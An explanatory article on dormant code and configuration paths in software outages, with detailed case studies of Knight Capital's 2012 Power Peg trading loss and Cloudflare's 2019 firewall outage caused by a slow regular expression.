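# Dormant code and configuration paths in major outages, and their parallels in AI pipelines

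## What is a dormant path, and why can it sit in a working system unnoticed?

A dormant path is code or configuration that is present in a running system but has not taken effect, or has not taken effect under the conditions in which it fails. Some of the largest software outages began when such a path finally took effect. One of them cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 2012, when code unused since 2003 ran again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A dormant path can go unnoticed because nobody has run the code, or applied the setting, under the conditions in which it fails. Age alone explains little, since the time between the mistake and the outage ranges from two weeks to many years.

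### Code paths, flags and configuration

A program contains forks, where the computer checks a condition to decide which branch of instructions to run. A code path is one route through those forks. Each request to a web service, such as a page load or a payment, takes one route, and most requests take the same few. A large program can therefore run for years without ever using some of its branches.

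Some forks depend on incoming data, and others on a flag, a setting (often just yes or no) that selects which code runs. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, gives the example of a team working on a town-planning game. Two programmers are writing a faster routine for one of the game's calculations, and they add a fork that runs the new routine if the flag is on and the old one if it is off. Both routines ship in the same program, so the team can switch between them without rewriting anything. Hodgson describes the unfinished side of such a fork as "latent code which may never be turned on".

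Flags are easy to add and easy to forget. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted them through the history of two large open-source programs: Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software development. A flag counted as active if it was still in the code, whether on or off. In August 2025 Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. Over about eight and a half years, Kubernetes programmers added 603 flags and removed 448. Both totals are probably too high, because one change that re-sorted the list alphabetically and removed some flags was counted as 112 additions and 123 removals. The count of active flags is more reliable, since Tërnava checked it against the programs' own listings.

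A flag is one item of configuration, the data that changes what a program does without changing its code. Network addresses, time limits, file locations and lists of rules are configuration too. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that operators of large cloud services make hundreds of configuration changes a day. It describes these changes as a common cause of failures in production, meaning the live systems that serve users.

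Engineers have two main chances to catch a bad change before it reaches everyone. A test runs all or part of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A staged rollout releases the change to a few machines or users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large services, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. When both methods miss a fault, the organisation usually writes a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up. Much of what outsiders know about outages comes from postmortems, usually written by the organisations that had the outages.

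### Fault, error and failure

Dependability theory, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code or a wrong setting. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as a bad number in memory. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service.

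Suppose a program divides a region's sales by its number of customers but has a fault: it doesn't check whether the region has any customers. For six years every region does, and the division works. Then the company opens a new region with no customers yet. The program divides by zero and has no valid result (the error), so the sales page stops loading (the failure). The new region is the trigger. A trigger can be any input, setting, load or date that makes a dormant path take effect.

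The chain can also stop partway if the program overwrites the bad number before anything uses it, or if a spare component masks the error.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. They add that most internal faults cycle between the two states, so a fault can cause an error once and then go years without causing another. They also argue that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". Such a fault becomes active only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, or above a certain load, and is hard to reproduce.

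A dormant fault is not quite the same as a dormant path. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), a report on keeping extreme-scale computers running, gives the example of incorrect code that lies outside the execution path, which is both. But plenty of unused code is correct, so a dormant path may contain no fault. It may acquire one later, without anyone editing it, if programmers change something it depends on. The same report uses "dormant" only for faults that eventually become active and "benign" for those that never do. This distinction is of limited use to an engineer looking at a running system, who can tell the two apart only in hindsight.

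*The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) notes that a glossary from the engineering body IEEE uses "error" for what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault. Outside computing, Reason (2000) described latent conditions in *Human error*, an article on medical accidents. These are weaknesses left in a system by designers' and managers' decisions, and they may lie dormant for years until they combine with someone's mistake and a local trigger.

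### Four kinds of dormant path

The most familiar kind of dormant path is retired code. Programmers stop using a feature but leave its code in place because deleting it takes work and leaving it causes no visible problems. Some flags appear to stay for good for the same reason. Tërnava found that 1.33% of flags in Kubernetes and 0.73% in GitLab had already lasted longer than any flag ever removed from the same program. Retired code can look trustworthy because it once worked, even though the rest of the program has usually changed since.

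New code that nothing in the program runs yet has no such record. Teams put it in the live system early so that they can merge unfinished work into the shared program and switch it on later with a flag. Hodgson advises that a flag for this purpose should generally last no more than a week or two, though flags that hold back a finished product feature may need longer. The median flag lifetimes in Kubernetes and GitLab are far longer than that. The comparison is a little unfair, since Tërnava counted flags of every sort and Kubernetes retires its flags through formal stages, but it suggests that flags meant to be temporary can last two years.

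Configuration for a service that is not yet live is easier to overlook, because there may be no new code to review. An operator might enter the new service's addresses or permissions weeks before launch. Even if one of them is wrong, traffic stays normal after the change, so everyone reasonably concludes that the change was safe. The mistake takes effect when the service starts, or when an unrelated change causes the system to load the settings early.

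Other routines, such as backups, error handlers and recovery procedures, run only when something else fails, so mistakes in their settings may go unnoticed until then. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined the source code behind 182 reliability settings in six widely used systems, such as those for fail-over (switching to a spare when the main component breaks). Depending on the system, 14.0% to 93.2% of these settings had no dedicated code to check them at start-up. That range somewhat overstates the problem, because a program that uses a setting while starting will often expose a mistake in it anyway. Allowing for this, 4.7% to 38.6% had no early check of any kind.

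In one case from the same study, an operator of Squid, a program that relays web traffic, had entered the location of a file that did not exist. Squid used that setting only for log rotation, when it periodically closes one log file and opens the next. It served requests normally for days, then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours. At a large American storage company that Xu and colleagues could not name, such delayed mistakes made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75.0% of the high-severity ones. One company's records are weak evidence for a general rate, but delayed mistakes would be expected to be more severe because a bad fail-over setting, for example, does its damage when the main component has already broken and the spare fails to take over.

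Safety controls can also be dormant paths. Hodgson mentions long-lived kill switches, which operators use to turn off non-essential features when a system is under unusual strain. If operators use a kill switch only once a year, its path is rarely exercised.

### Why tests and trial releases miss them

Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that ran at least once during testing. Low coverage means that some code was never tested, but even at 100%, some branches may have run only with easy data on an idle machine. A path can therefore count as covered and still be dormant under the conditions in which it fails.

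Each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of versions of a program to test. One flag gives two versions, two flags give four, and 20 flags give 2^20, or 1,048,576. At a minute per test, trying every combination would take about two years, and 20 flags is far fewer than the 403 in GitLab.

Teams can usually test far fewer combinations of settings than the total number possible. Hodgson argues that most flags do not interact, and that a team should mainly test the settings it expects to have live, plus the fallback with the new flags off. NIST, the US standards institute, also reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and it has not seen a failure that needed more than six. Testers can therefore choose tests that each cover many small combinations at once. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* shows that 33 tests are enough to cover every setting of every three switches in a system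 with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible states.

So the number of combinations is probably not the main obstacle. A scheme like Kuhn's covers only the factors that somebody has listed, and a dormant path may depend on one that nobody listed, such as a date, a level of load or the failure of a neighbouring system. Tests that follow Hodgson's advice can also miss retired code. A flag that has been off for years, and that nobody plans to turn on, is off in both the expected settings and the fallback. It is on only in the extra run with every flag on, which many teams do but which Hodgson does not put first.

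A staged rollout avoids part of this problem, because real users supply inputs that no tester would have invented. The question is then how many of them the trial needs. Suppose that a faulty branch runs, at random, once in a million requests, and that the trial handles 100,000 requests. Each request misses the branch with probability 0.999999. All of them miss it with probability 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, which is about 0.905. The chance that the trial meets the branch at least once is what remains:

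1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The branch therefore never runs in roughly nine trials out of ten, and the release looks clean. A trial would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of running the branch at least once. If the full service handles ten million requests a day, the branch will run about ten times on the first day after release.

Even 9.5% overestimates the chance of detection. One failed request in 100,000 is an error rate of 0.001%, which engineers could easily mistake for background noise unless the failure also crashed the machine.

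The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same from one request to the next, but they often change. Google warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal them. If a branch runs only at peak load, its probability of running during a night-time trial is zero instead of one in a million. The probability is also zero for a branch whose trigger does not exist yet, such as an option that no customer has chosen or a date that has not arrived. With a probability of zero, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0 for any number of requests n. Extending the trial from a day to a month therefore helps only if the trigger appears within that month.

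## How did trading code retired in 2003 lose Knight Capital $460 million in 2012?

On 27 July 2012, Knight Capital began installing code on its servers for a new kind of customer order. Nothing went wrong until 1 August, when the market for those orders opened. That morning a server that had missed the update ran a routine Knight had stopped using in 2003. In about 45 minutes the firm built up more than $6.6 billion of share positions that no customer had asked for. The fullest official account is the order that the SEC issued in October 2013 to settle its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

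### How the fault got in

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of that trading went through SMARS, an automated router that decided where to send each order. Other parts of Knight's system sent SMARS a parent order, such as an instruction to buy 5,000 shares. One exchange might not have that many on offer at a good price, so SMARS sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues that had shares available.

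Power Peg, an old routine in the SMARS router, relied on a function that added up the shares traded so far. Once the total matched the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

The SEC order does not settle what Power Peg was for, and other accounts differ, though the failure works the same way under each. Henrico Dolfing's case study (2019) describes a test program that bought high and sold low to move prices in a controlled environment. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which draws on Knight insiders at second or third hand, describes a tool for traders who wanted to keep an offer open at a fixed price. SMARS would renew the offer each time somebody took it, up to a very large total.

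Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the dormant code on its servers, where an order with the right flag could still trigger it. As far as the record shows, the code would still have worked correctly at that point.

The fault dates from 2005. According to the SEC, Knight wanted to use the counting function in another application, and its programmers moved the function to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence. After the move, Power Peg no longer had access to the count. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and no orders used the routine, so the fault did not appear in live trading either.

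*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a more embarrassing account of 2005, in which Power Peg still had automated tests. When the tests began to fail during the rewrite, programmers deleted them because nobody used the feature any more. If this is true, the tests caught the fault, but the staff assumed the tests were out of date. The SEC order contains nothing about deleted tests, so the story is unconfirmed.

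Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange set up its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, less than a month before its planned start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code for these retail orders and marked them with the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg in the same release, so that a "yes" would select the new code instead. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight reused the flag because orders travelled between programs in a compact fixed format that had no room for another one.

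Because Knight reused the flag, "yes" meant a retail order on a server with the new code and Power Peg on a server with the old code. This was harmless as long as every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived.

Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few of its eight servers at a time over successive days, and a technician did not copy it to the last one. The SEC found that no second technician reviewed the work and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

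The staged installation could have exposed the mistake only if somebody had sent a flagged order to the eighth server. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight tried some retail orders on a live server before the launch. That server had the new code, so the trial succeeded. Only one of the eight servers lacked the new code, so a trial on a server picked at random would have had a 12.5% chance of finding the problem.

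### One order through two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares and SMARS sends child orders for 100 at a time. The SEC did not publish the code, but the eighth server behaved as if the count of completed trades had stuck at zero.

| Child order | Shares bought so far | Still to buy, on an updated server | Still to buy, on the eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 200 | 300 |
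| Second | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Third | 300 | 0, so the server stops | 300 |
| Fourth | 400 | No order sent | 300 |
| Fifth | 500 | No order sent | 300 |

Both servers receive the same order for 300 shares, with the flag set to "yes". The updated server runs the new retail code, buys 300 shares and stops. The eighth server runs Power Peg, which sends a child order and buys 100 shares but has no record of them. Its remaining quantity stays at 300, so it sends another child order, and the loop never ends on its own. In dependability theory, the fault is the missing link to the count, the trigger is a flagged order reaching that server, the error is the wrong remaining quantity, and the failure is the stream of unwanted trades.

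The SEC counted 212 parent orders that went through the defective code. In about 45 minutes, they produced over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per parent order, and nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so no single trade would have looked strange.

Because some of the customers were buying and others were selling, Knight ended the morning with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in another 74. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

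Knight lost the money getting out of these positions. Bloomberg News (2012) reported in *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* that the exchange's parent company cancelled trades in only six of the 140 securities it reviewed. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, then reported $461.1 million, including related costs, in its results for the third quarter of 2012. The trading loss itself was $457.6 million of that, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. A group of investors put in $400 million within a week and took most of the company in return. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013.

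### Why it ran for 45 minutes

The first sign of trouble came from retail orders that some customers had sent for early trading. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC found that the missed server had caused them, but that Knight had never designed such messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

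Most of Knight's checks against mistaken orders ran before orders reached SMARS. They applied to the 212 parent orders, which were valid. The excess orders originated later, inside the router, and no control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. One limit kept the prices of child orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 had, and it did not restrict the number of orders.

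Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no link to pass this on to SMARS. The extra trades piled up in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an open order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

Senior staff could see the 33 Account growing on PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, but PMON displayed positions only after the trades had happened and could not block new ones. It raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. Under heavy trading, it fell behind and gave wrong figures. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the trades were coming from. Knight already had automatic shut-offs for certain strategies in one trading group, but nothing similar covered the router.

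Stock exchange officials also noticed the problem and contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012). By the third minute, trading on the exchange was running at more than double the recent average. People who spoke to Bloomberg News said Knight's staff went through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

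During this search they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which restored the old version, including Power Peg. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers, instead of just one, now treated it as a call to Power Peg.

Rolling back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad release, and the new code was an obvious possible cause. Knight's filing of 9 August, which Mondo Visione reprinted in *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), linked the trouble to "the installation that day of trading software". The old version had run cleanly for years, but only while no orders carried the Power Peg flag, so its record was no evidence of how it would handle orders that did. The SEC does not say how many of the 212 orders arrived after the rollback, so the rollback's share of the loss is unknown.

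Sources disagree about when the trading stopped. Henrico Dolfing writes that engineers shut SMARS down at 9:58, while *The Knight Capital Disaster* puts the end at 10:15, which fits the SEC's figure of 45 minutes. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues published volume figures that suggest the worst was over before then, since trading peaked at 9:58 and was nearly back to its recent average by 10:15.

Other traders were baffled that Knight had not switched the program off. "Even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me," a former high-speed trader told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so the engineers kept looking for the cause while the program continued to send orders.

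Even with a kill switch, Knight might not have stopped the trading within a minute. At an SEC meeting that October, Nasdaq's chief information officer warned against treating such switches as "the big red easy button" (The Register, 2012). *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that had put unusual effort into reliability and had a set procedure for incidents. When a ship's anchor cut its transatlantic data cables in 2017, the firm still needed almost 30 minutes to decide to use its kill switch. The case only partly excuses Knight, because Tyler Capital was losing its view of its trades rather than hundreds of millions of dollars, and Min and Borch expect most firms to react much faster to a critical failure.

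### Would simple checks have averted the loss?

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have caught the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. It also concluded that connecting the e-mails to Knight's monitoring could have done the same, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken count. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, adopted in 2010, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

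John Allspaw, an engineer who works on keeping large websites running, objected that same month on his blog Kitchen Soap. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* argued that engineers were wrong to read the order as a postmortem. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, which produces a list of things people failed to do but cannot explain why they acted as they did. Allspaw assumes that people do what makes sense to them, given their goals and what they can see at the time. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, and an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat needs to find out why.

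Allspaw also thinks the size of the loss distorts how people judge Knight. He asks whether readers would find its precautions any less prudent if the same mistake had cost $1,000 or less. He questions how damning the 97 e-mailed warnings are, because the SEC order doesn't establish whether staff had received such messages before or had any reason to trust them. He points out that many engineers would have tried the rollback too.

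He is right about the gap, and it matters in practice because nobody can say which kind of double-check Knight needed without knowing what the first technician saw. *The Knight Capital Disaster* claims that the operations team installed the code with a script, and that when one server, down for maintenance, refused the connection, the script skipped it and reported success. Some of the paper's details, such as its count of ten servers, conflict with the SEC's findings, so it may well be wrong about the script too. But if something like this happened, a second technician who looked at the same report would have approved the installation. The check would have worked only if it compared the code on each server.

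Allspaw (2019) also compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which found a fault in its systems in July 2015 and deliberately halted trading for about three hours. He recalled that critics blamed the exchange for stopping over a routine glitch, after earlier critics had blamed Knight for not stopping. He and three colleagues had written at the time that the halt was a success. His complaint about the commentators is fair, but it does less to defend Knight. The exchange's staff accepted a definite loss to avoid an unknown one, and Knight had not prepared its own staff to make that choice.

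The SEC order gives at least part of the reason Knight moved the counting function in 2005, which is that Knight wanted to use it in another application. Allspaw complains that readers never learn why Knight moved it, but the explanation is in the order's section on violations, most of which he skipped as a restatement of rules.

His larger claim, that the order should not be used for prevention at all, goes too far. The counterfactual "A limit on total positions would have stopped the orders" can be true and useful to the next firm, even though it doesn't show what anyone was thinking that morning. A reader signing as JC argued under Allspaw's post that the SEC had required such limits since 2010, so asking for them was not hindsight. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, because ten trading firms would give ten different answers about which limits were "appropriate". But Knight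 had no firm-wide limit connected to its orders at all, so this reply is weaker than it would be if Knight had set a limit slightly too high.

The finance blogger J. R. Varma had a different reason to doubt that SMARS needed its own checks. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* he agreed that Knight had been careless, and ranked the missing retest of 2005 as the worst failure and the missed server as perhaps the least. But he noted that the two biggest failures, in 2003 and 2005, came before the 2010 rule, and he suspected the SEC of padding its case with weaker charges. He argued that code callable only by other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for the password again at every step. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a password stays the same after the first check, whereas SMARS created new orders after the upstream checks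 had finished, and those orders did the damage.

An earlier loss is the hardest warning to judge. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend recovery exercise, and on Monday morning it sent out prices based on that data, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC it did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Allspaw calls citing this loss as a warning cherry-picking, since anyone who knows the outcome can find signs of it in earlier events. Richard Cook, a safety researcher, went further in a comment on Allspaw's post, arguing that no investigation can be free of this bias because experiments show that knowing the outcome biases people's judgements even after they are warned about it. Still, Knight could have learned from the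 2011 loss without foreseeing Power Peg, because it already knew that a system could send bad prices into the market.

Some of the SEC's remedies depend on somebody thinking of the right thing in advance, such as retesting an unused routine or reading a particular set of e-mails, but a limit on total positions would have stopped the orders even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg was there. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, even a limit of $200 million, a hundred times the one on the 33 Account, would have cut off the orders in under a minute and a half, though it would have taken longer if the trading started slowly.

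## Why did one firewall rule stop Cloudflare's network in 2019?

On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare, whose servers relay and protect the traffic of millions of websites, added a new rule to its firewall, and at the worst point the network lost 82% of its traffic. Unlike Power Peg at Knight, the rule had not been lying unused, but the software that ran it had been neglected. The engine that matched rules against web traffic had no limit on how much work it could do for one match. A separate protection against excessive processor use had been missing for weeks, because engineers had removed it by mistake while refactoring the firewall (reorganising its code) to use less processor time.

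The fullest account is *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by Graham-Cumming (2019), Cloudflare's chief technology officer, who also wrote the firewall's original code.

### How the engine searched

A web application firewall checks each request to a website for signs of an attack before passing it on. Cloudflare wanted the new rule to catch a kind of malicious JavaScript that attackers plant in web pages. The rule described the suspicious text with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns. The slow part was `.*(?:.*=.*)`. The dot stands for any character, the star means any number of them, including none, and the brackets only group part of the pattern. Graham-Cumming therefore simplifies it to `.*.*=.*`, which matches anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything.

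A single "anything" before the equals sign would match exactly the same text. The second one adds nothing except work, because Cloudflare's engine, a widely used library called PCRE, searched by backtracking. A backtracking engine tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if that fails it returns to its most recent choice and tries the next option. Each star starts by taking as many characters as it can. For the text `x=x`, the engine makes six attempts to find the equals sign:

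| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes, and the last `.*` takes the final `x` |

Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps for this match, including the smaller moves between attempts. With two x's after the equals sign the engine needs 33 steps, with three it needs 45, and with twenty it needs 555. If n is the number of x's after the equals sign, one formula fits all four counts:

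steps = n² + 7n + 15

For n = 20, the formula gives 400 + 140 + 15 = 555 steps. We calculated the formula from the published counts, and it does not appear in the postmortem. It has a squared term because the engine tries every way of dividing the text between the first two stars until one works. The engine makes 6 attempts when n is 1 and 253 when n is 20. If the formula also holds for longer text, a thousand x's would take just over a million steps.

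Text with no equals sign takes even more work. For twenty x's on their own, the engine needs 4,067 steps to establish that the pattern does not match. It never finds a match that would let it stop early, and it probably also starts again from the second x, the third and so on, since a match could begin anywhere. It would then have to reject 1,771 combinations, compared with 231 from the first x alone. Firewall rules also normally fail to match. According to Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020), almost all requests are harmless, and the firewall has to run most of its rules on nearly every one.

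The same article calls the rule's running time exponential, but the published counts for the simplified pattern grow far more slowly. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on slow regular expressions, includes examples of both kinds of growth. The work for `a*a*` can rise with the square of the text's length, while the work for `(aa*)*`, which has one repetition inside another, can double with every extra character. At 20 characters, that is roughly 400 steps compared with a million. Cloudflare's pattern seems to belong to the slower-growing class, but it still occupied every processor core that handled web traffic.

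### Engines that avoid the problem

In 1968, the computer scientist Ken Thompson published a matching method that needs no backtracking. It keeps a list of every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, and updates the list once per character. For `x=x`, the list starts with the first and second `.*`, since either could take the next character. The first x leaves the list unchanged. The equals sign adds the final `.*`, which completes the match, and the last x changes nothing. Matching `x=x` therefore takes three updates, and adding twenty characters to the text would add twenty updates.

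*Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) gives the worst-case time for Thompson's method as proportional to |Q|² × |s|, where |Q| is the number of places in the pattern and |s| is the length of the text. For a given rule, |Q| is fixed, so doubling the length of a request roughly doubles the worst-case time.

Thompson's method, however, cannot handle some patterns, including those with backreferences. A backreference requires the text to repeat something matched earlier, such as the same word twice in a row. According to the same paper, this is why the engines in Perl, Python, Java and PHP use backtracking, while those in Go and Rust use Thompson's method and do not support backreferences. Cloudflare's rule contained no backreference, so the company ran the risk of backtracking for a feature the rule did not use.

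Many programmers still use backtracking regex engines. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the engines of nine programming languages and rated only Go's and Rust's as safe. Python's had no defence. JavaScript's main engine gained a Thompson-style alternative in 2020, but in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, programmers have to switch it on with a flag. The researchers also tested a sample of 1,000 risky patterns with all the available defences switched on. They found no remaining exponential slowdowns in JavaScript or C#, but milder slowdowns of the kind that hit Cloudflare persisted in JavaScript and Java.

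Security researchers mostly study these patterns because an attacker could send text chosen to make the matching slow. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of such an attack. No attacker caused the two large outages they cite, at the programming site Stack Overflow in 2016 and at Cloudflare.

### Why the checks passed

A colleague approved the rule, and its author merged it at 13:31 UTC. The reviewer may not have known what to look for. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) cites a 2019 study in which only 38% of developers knew that slow patterns could be used to overload a service. Firewall engineers are presumably better informed, but even they would struggle to judge a pattern's speed by eye. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Contributors, mitigators & risks* notes that a regular expression specifies what to find but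 not how the computer should find it. Small edits can also have large effects. Adding a semicolon to the end of the simplified pattern would raise the work of checking `x=` followed by twenty x's from 555 steps to 5,353.

The automated tests ran next, at 13:37. They sent the firewall a large set of requests, some that it should block and some that it should let through, and the new rule passed. None of the tests measured processor use. According to the logs, the test suite also took no longer than before, and Graham-Cumming does not explain why the run time stayed the same. The time a match takes depends on the text as well as the pattern, so the test requests may have been too short to slow it down, or may rarely have got past the opening part of the rule. If so, timing the whole suite would have exposed the fault only if it had included requests that made the matching slow.

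As a precaution, Cloudflare also released the rule in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real traffic and logs what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This prevents the most obvious danger of a new firewall rule, turning away legitimate visitors. It doesn't protect against a slow rule, because the servers still have to run the rule, and they ran it on the same processors that were serving customers. Surfing Complexity counts this as a separate contributing factor, while accepting that engineers learn most from a realistic simulation. Simulating on a small share of real traffic would have kept much of that realism.

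Cloudflare released its software in stages over hours or days. A new version went first to a location that handled only employees' traffic, then to one with some non-paying customers, then to three more with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the whole network. Cloudflare did not stage firewall rules this way. It sent them out through Quicksilver, its system for distributing configuration, which delivered 99% of changes to every Cloudflare machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds.

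Plouviez's *Introducing Quicksilver* explains that each server keeps its own copy of the configuration, so a data centre can keep answering requests even if it loses contact with the rest of the network. Changes pass from a few central machines through intermediate ones to the servers, and each change carries a serial number, so a server that misses one can detect the gap. A similar system might have helped Knight avoid leaving one server without the update. At Cloudflare, the system also delivered a bad rule to every server.

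Cloudflare had good reason to want to release firewall rules quickly, because attackers soon begin exploiting newly published weaknesses. In May 2019, a quick release had helped it protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. The July change was routine, but the written procedure also let routine changes go worldwide at once.

A staged rollout would very probably have caught this fault, because the firewall ran most of its rules on nearly every request and the first alarm came within three minutes of the release. Trial releases tend to miss faults in branches that run only once in a million requests. A trial at the employees-only location might have been enough, if its traffic included the kind of text that made the rule slow.

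### The 27 minutes

The rule went out at 13:42. At 13:45 an automatic external test of the firewall raised the first alarm, and many more followed. Visitors saw a "502" error page because Cloudflare's front-line servers were still running but could not reach the overloaded processes behind them.

Some staff suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 the performance team's live processor data from one machine had pointed to the firewall, and the engineers had ruled out an attack. At 14:02 they proposed a "global terminate", a kill switch that turns off one component across the whole network.

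Cloudflare's engineers took another five minutes to use the firewall's global kill switch. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so the outage had also shut staff out of their control panel. To reach other internal systems, they had to use a bypass, which worked even though it was also a dormant path that they rarely used and had not practised enough. Some engineers had lost their access because a security feature disabled the credentials of anyone who did not use the control panel often. This is a sensible precaution against stolen accounts, but it tends to lock out people who need the panel only in an emergency.

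A team member turned the firewall off at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor use were back to normal. Finding the faulty component took 18 minutes of the 27-minute outage, and the access problems account for at most five.

Websites went without these firewall rules for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working. To check that they had the right cause, the engineers moved paying customers' traffic away from one city and tried both the suspect change and the rollback on some of the remaining traffic. At 14:52 they switched the firewall back on worldwide.

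### Eleven causes, and the repairs

Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes and warns that settling on a single root cause "may obscure the reality". Five of them explain why the outage happened: the pattern, the missing protection, the engine, the tests and the procedure for releasing rules. The rest prolonged it or made it harder on customers. Besides the trouble with access and credentials, the alert for the worldwide drop in traffic was slow to fire, and the rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall, which would have taken too long. Staff were slow to update the status page, so customers learned little from it. Customers also could not change their settings, because Cloudflare's dashboard ran through the network that had failed.

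Correcting the slow pattern would have achieved little by itself. The firewall had 3,868 managed rules, and the team had handled 476 requests to change them in 60 days, or about eight a day, so somebody was likely to write another slow pattern eventually. The lost protection matters more because it did not depend on anyone spotting a bad rule. In this respect it resembled the limit on total positions that Knight lacked, except that Cloudflare had once had its protection.

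Surfing Complexity asks why such an outage had not happened earlier. Perhaps nobody at Cloudflare had written a pattern that used so much CPU before, or perhaps the protection had kept such patterns from causing an outage until the refactoring removed it. The postmortem does not settle this. The second explanation fits the timing, since Cloudflare had gone six years without a global outage and then had one within weeks of losing the protection. But one outage is weak evidence, and Graham-Cumming says only that the protection "would have helped". He reports that engineers inspected all 3,868 rules by hand for similar patterns, but he does not report how many they found, a number that would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

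Nobody noticed that the protection was gone, probably because a safeguard like this has no visible effect on a normal day. The firewall blocked the same requests without it, and the tests checked only whether the right requests were blocked.

Surfing Complexity also objects to phrases in the postmortem such as "took too long", which criticise the rollback plan and the alert without explaining how they came to be that way. Allspaw made a similar complaint about the SEC's order on Knight. The blog suggests asking instead whether anyone had ever carried out the rollback plan before, which is more useful because if nobody had, Cloudflare could not have known how slow it was.

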